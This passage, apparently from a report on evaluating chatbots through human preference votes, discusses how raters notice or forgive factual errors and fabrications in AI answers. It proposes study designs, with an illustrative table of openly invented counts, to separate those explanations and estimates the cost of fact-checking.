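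*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations from a study of people's preferences. Only 12 of the responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda. So even a voter who looks for errors may penalize an accurate answer.

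*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) works on a larger scale, using an AI model to score the factual accuracy of every response in a sample of Arena votes. This lets readers compare accuracy with votes, but the researchers chose the grader for its low cost, and the votes don't show which errors people noticed.

The System Hallucination Scale's developers have proposed a study of at least 200 conversations, in which experts would check each factual claim and compare the results with the users' ratings. They predict a correlation of at least 0.4 between perceived and actual accuracy. They say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.2. They also predict that users will overrate chatbots that state their errors confidently.

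### How a joint study could separate the two explanations

In a study of votes, raters would also need to mark which statements they had thought were false, and do so after voting but before seeing any fact-check. Raters who see the fact-check first may wrongly remember having doubted a statement, much as feedback changes what eyewitnesses remember about their own certainty.

Suppose two such studies each collect 1,000 votes on pairs of answers that are equally good except that one contains a fabrication. The counts below are invented.

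| | Raters who noticed | Of these, chose the fabricated answer | Raters who didn't notice | Of these, chose the fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
| Study 2 | 800 | 380 (48%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |

The fabricated answer got 480 of 1,000 votes in both studies, but for different reasons. In Study 1, most people missed the error, and those who saw it usually voted against the answer. If everyone had noticed the error and voted the way those people did, the answer would have received 300 votes. In Study 2, most people saw the error and forgave it, so pointing it out to the rest would change almost nothing. Giving raters the evidence would fix the problem in Study 1, but fixing the one in Study 2 would require scoring accuracy separately from preference.

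People who notice errors may differ from those who don't, for example by knowing more or caring more about accuracy. Researchers could control for this by showing the fact-check to a random half of the raters before they vote. The difference between the two halves' votes would show how much knowing about the error affects their choices.

The main obstacle is the time needed for checking. If one comparison in five had a fabrication in only one of the answers, the researchers would have to check 5,000 comparisons to find 1,000 like this. A rough estimate for checking a Search Arena pair is eight minutes, so 5,000 would take about 670 hours. HUMAINE's conversations are longer and would take more time.

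Petrova and colleagues have released HUMAINE's votes and a classification of the conversations but not the conversations themselves, so only Prolific could run the fact-check on past votes. Outside researchers could start with the 2,000 Maverick comparisons, which include the questions, answers and votes. They could check whether the more accurate answer usually won, but would need new raters to learn which errors people notice.
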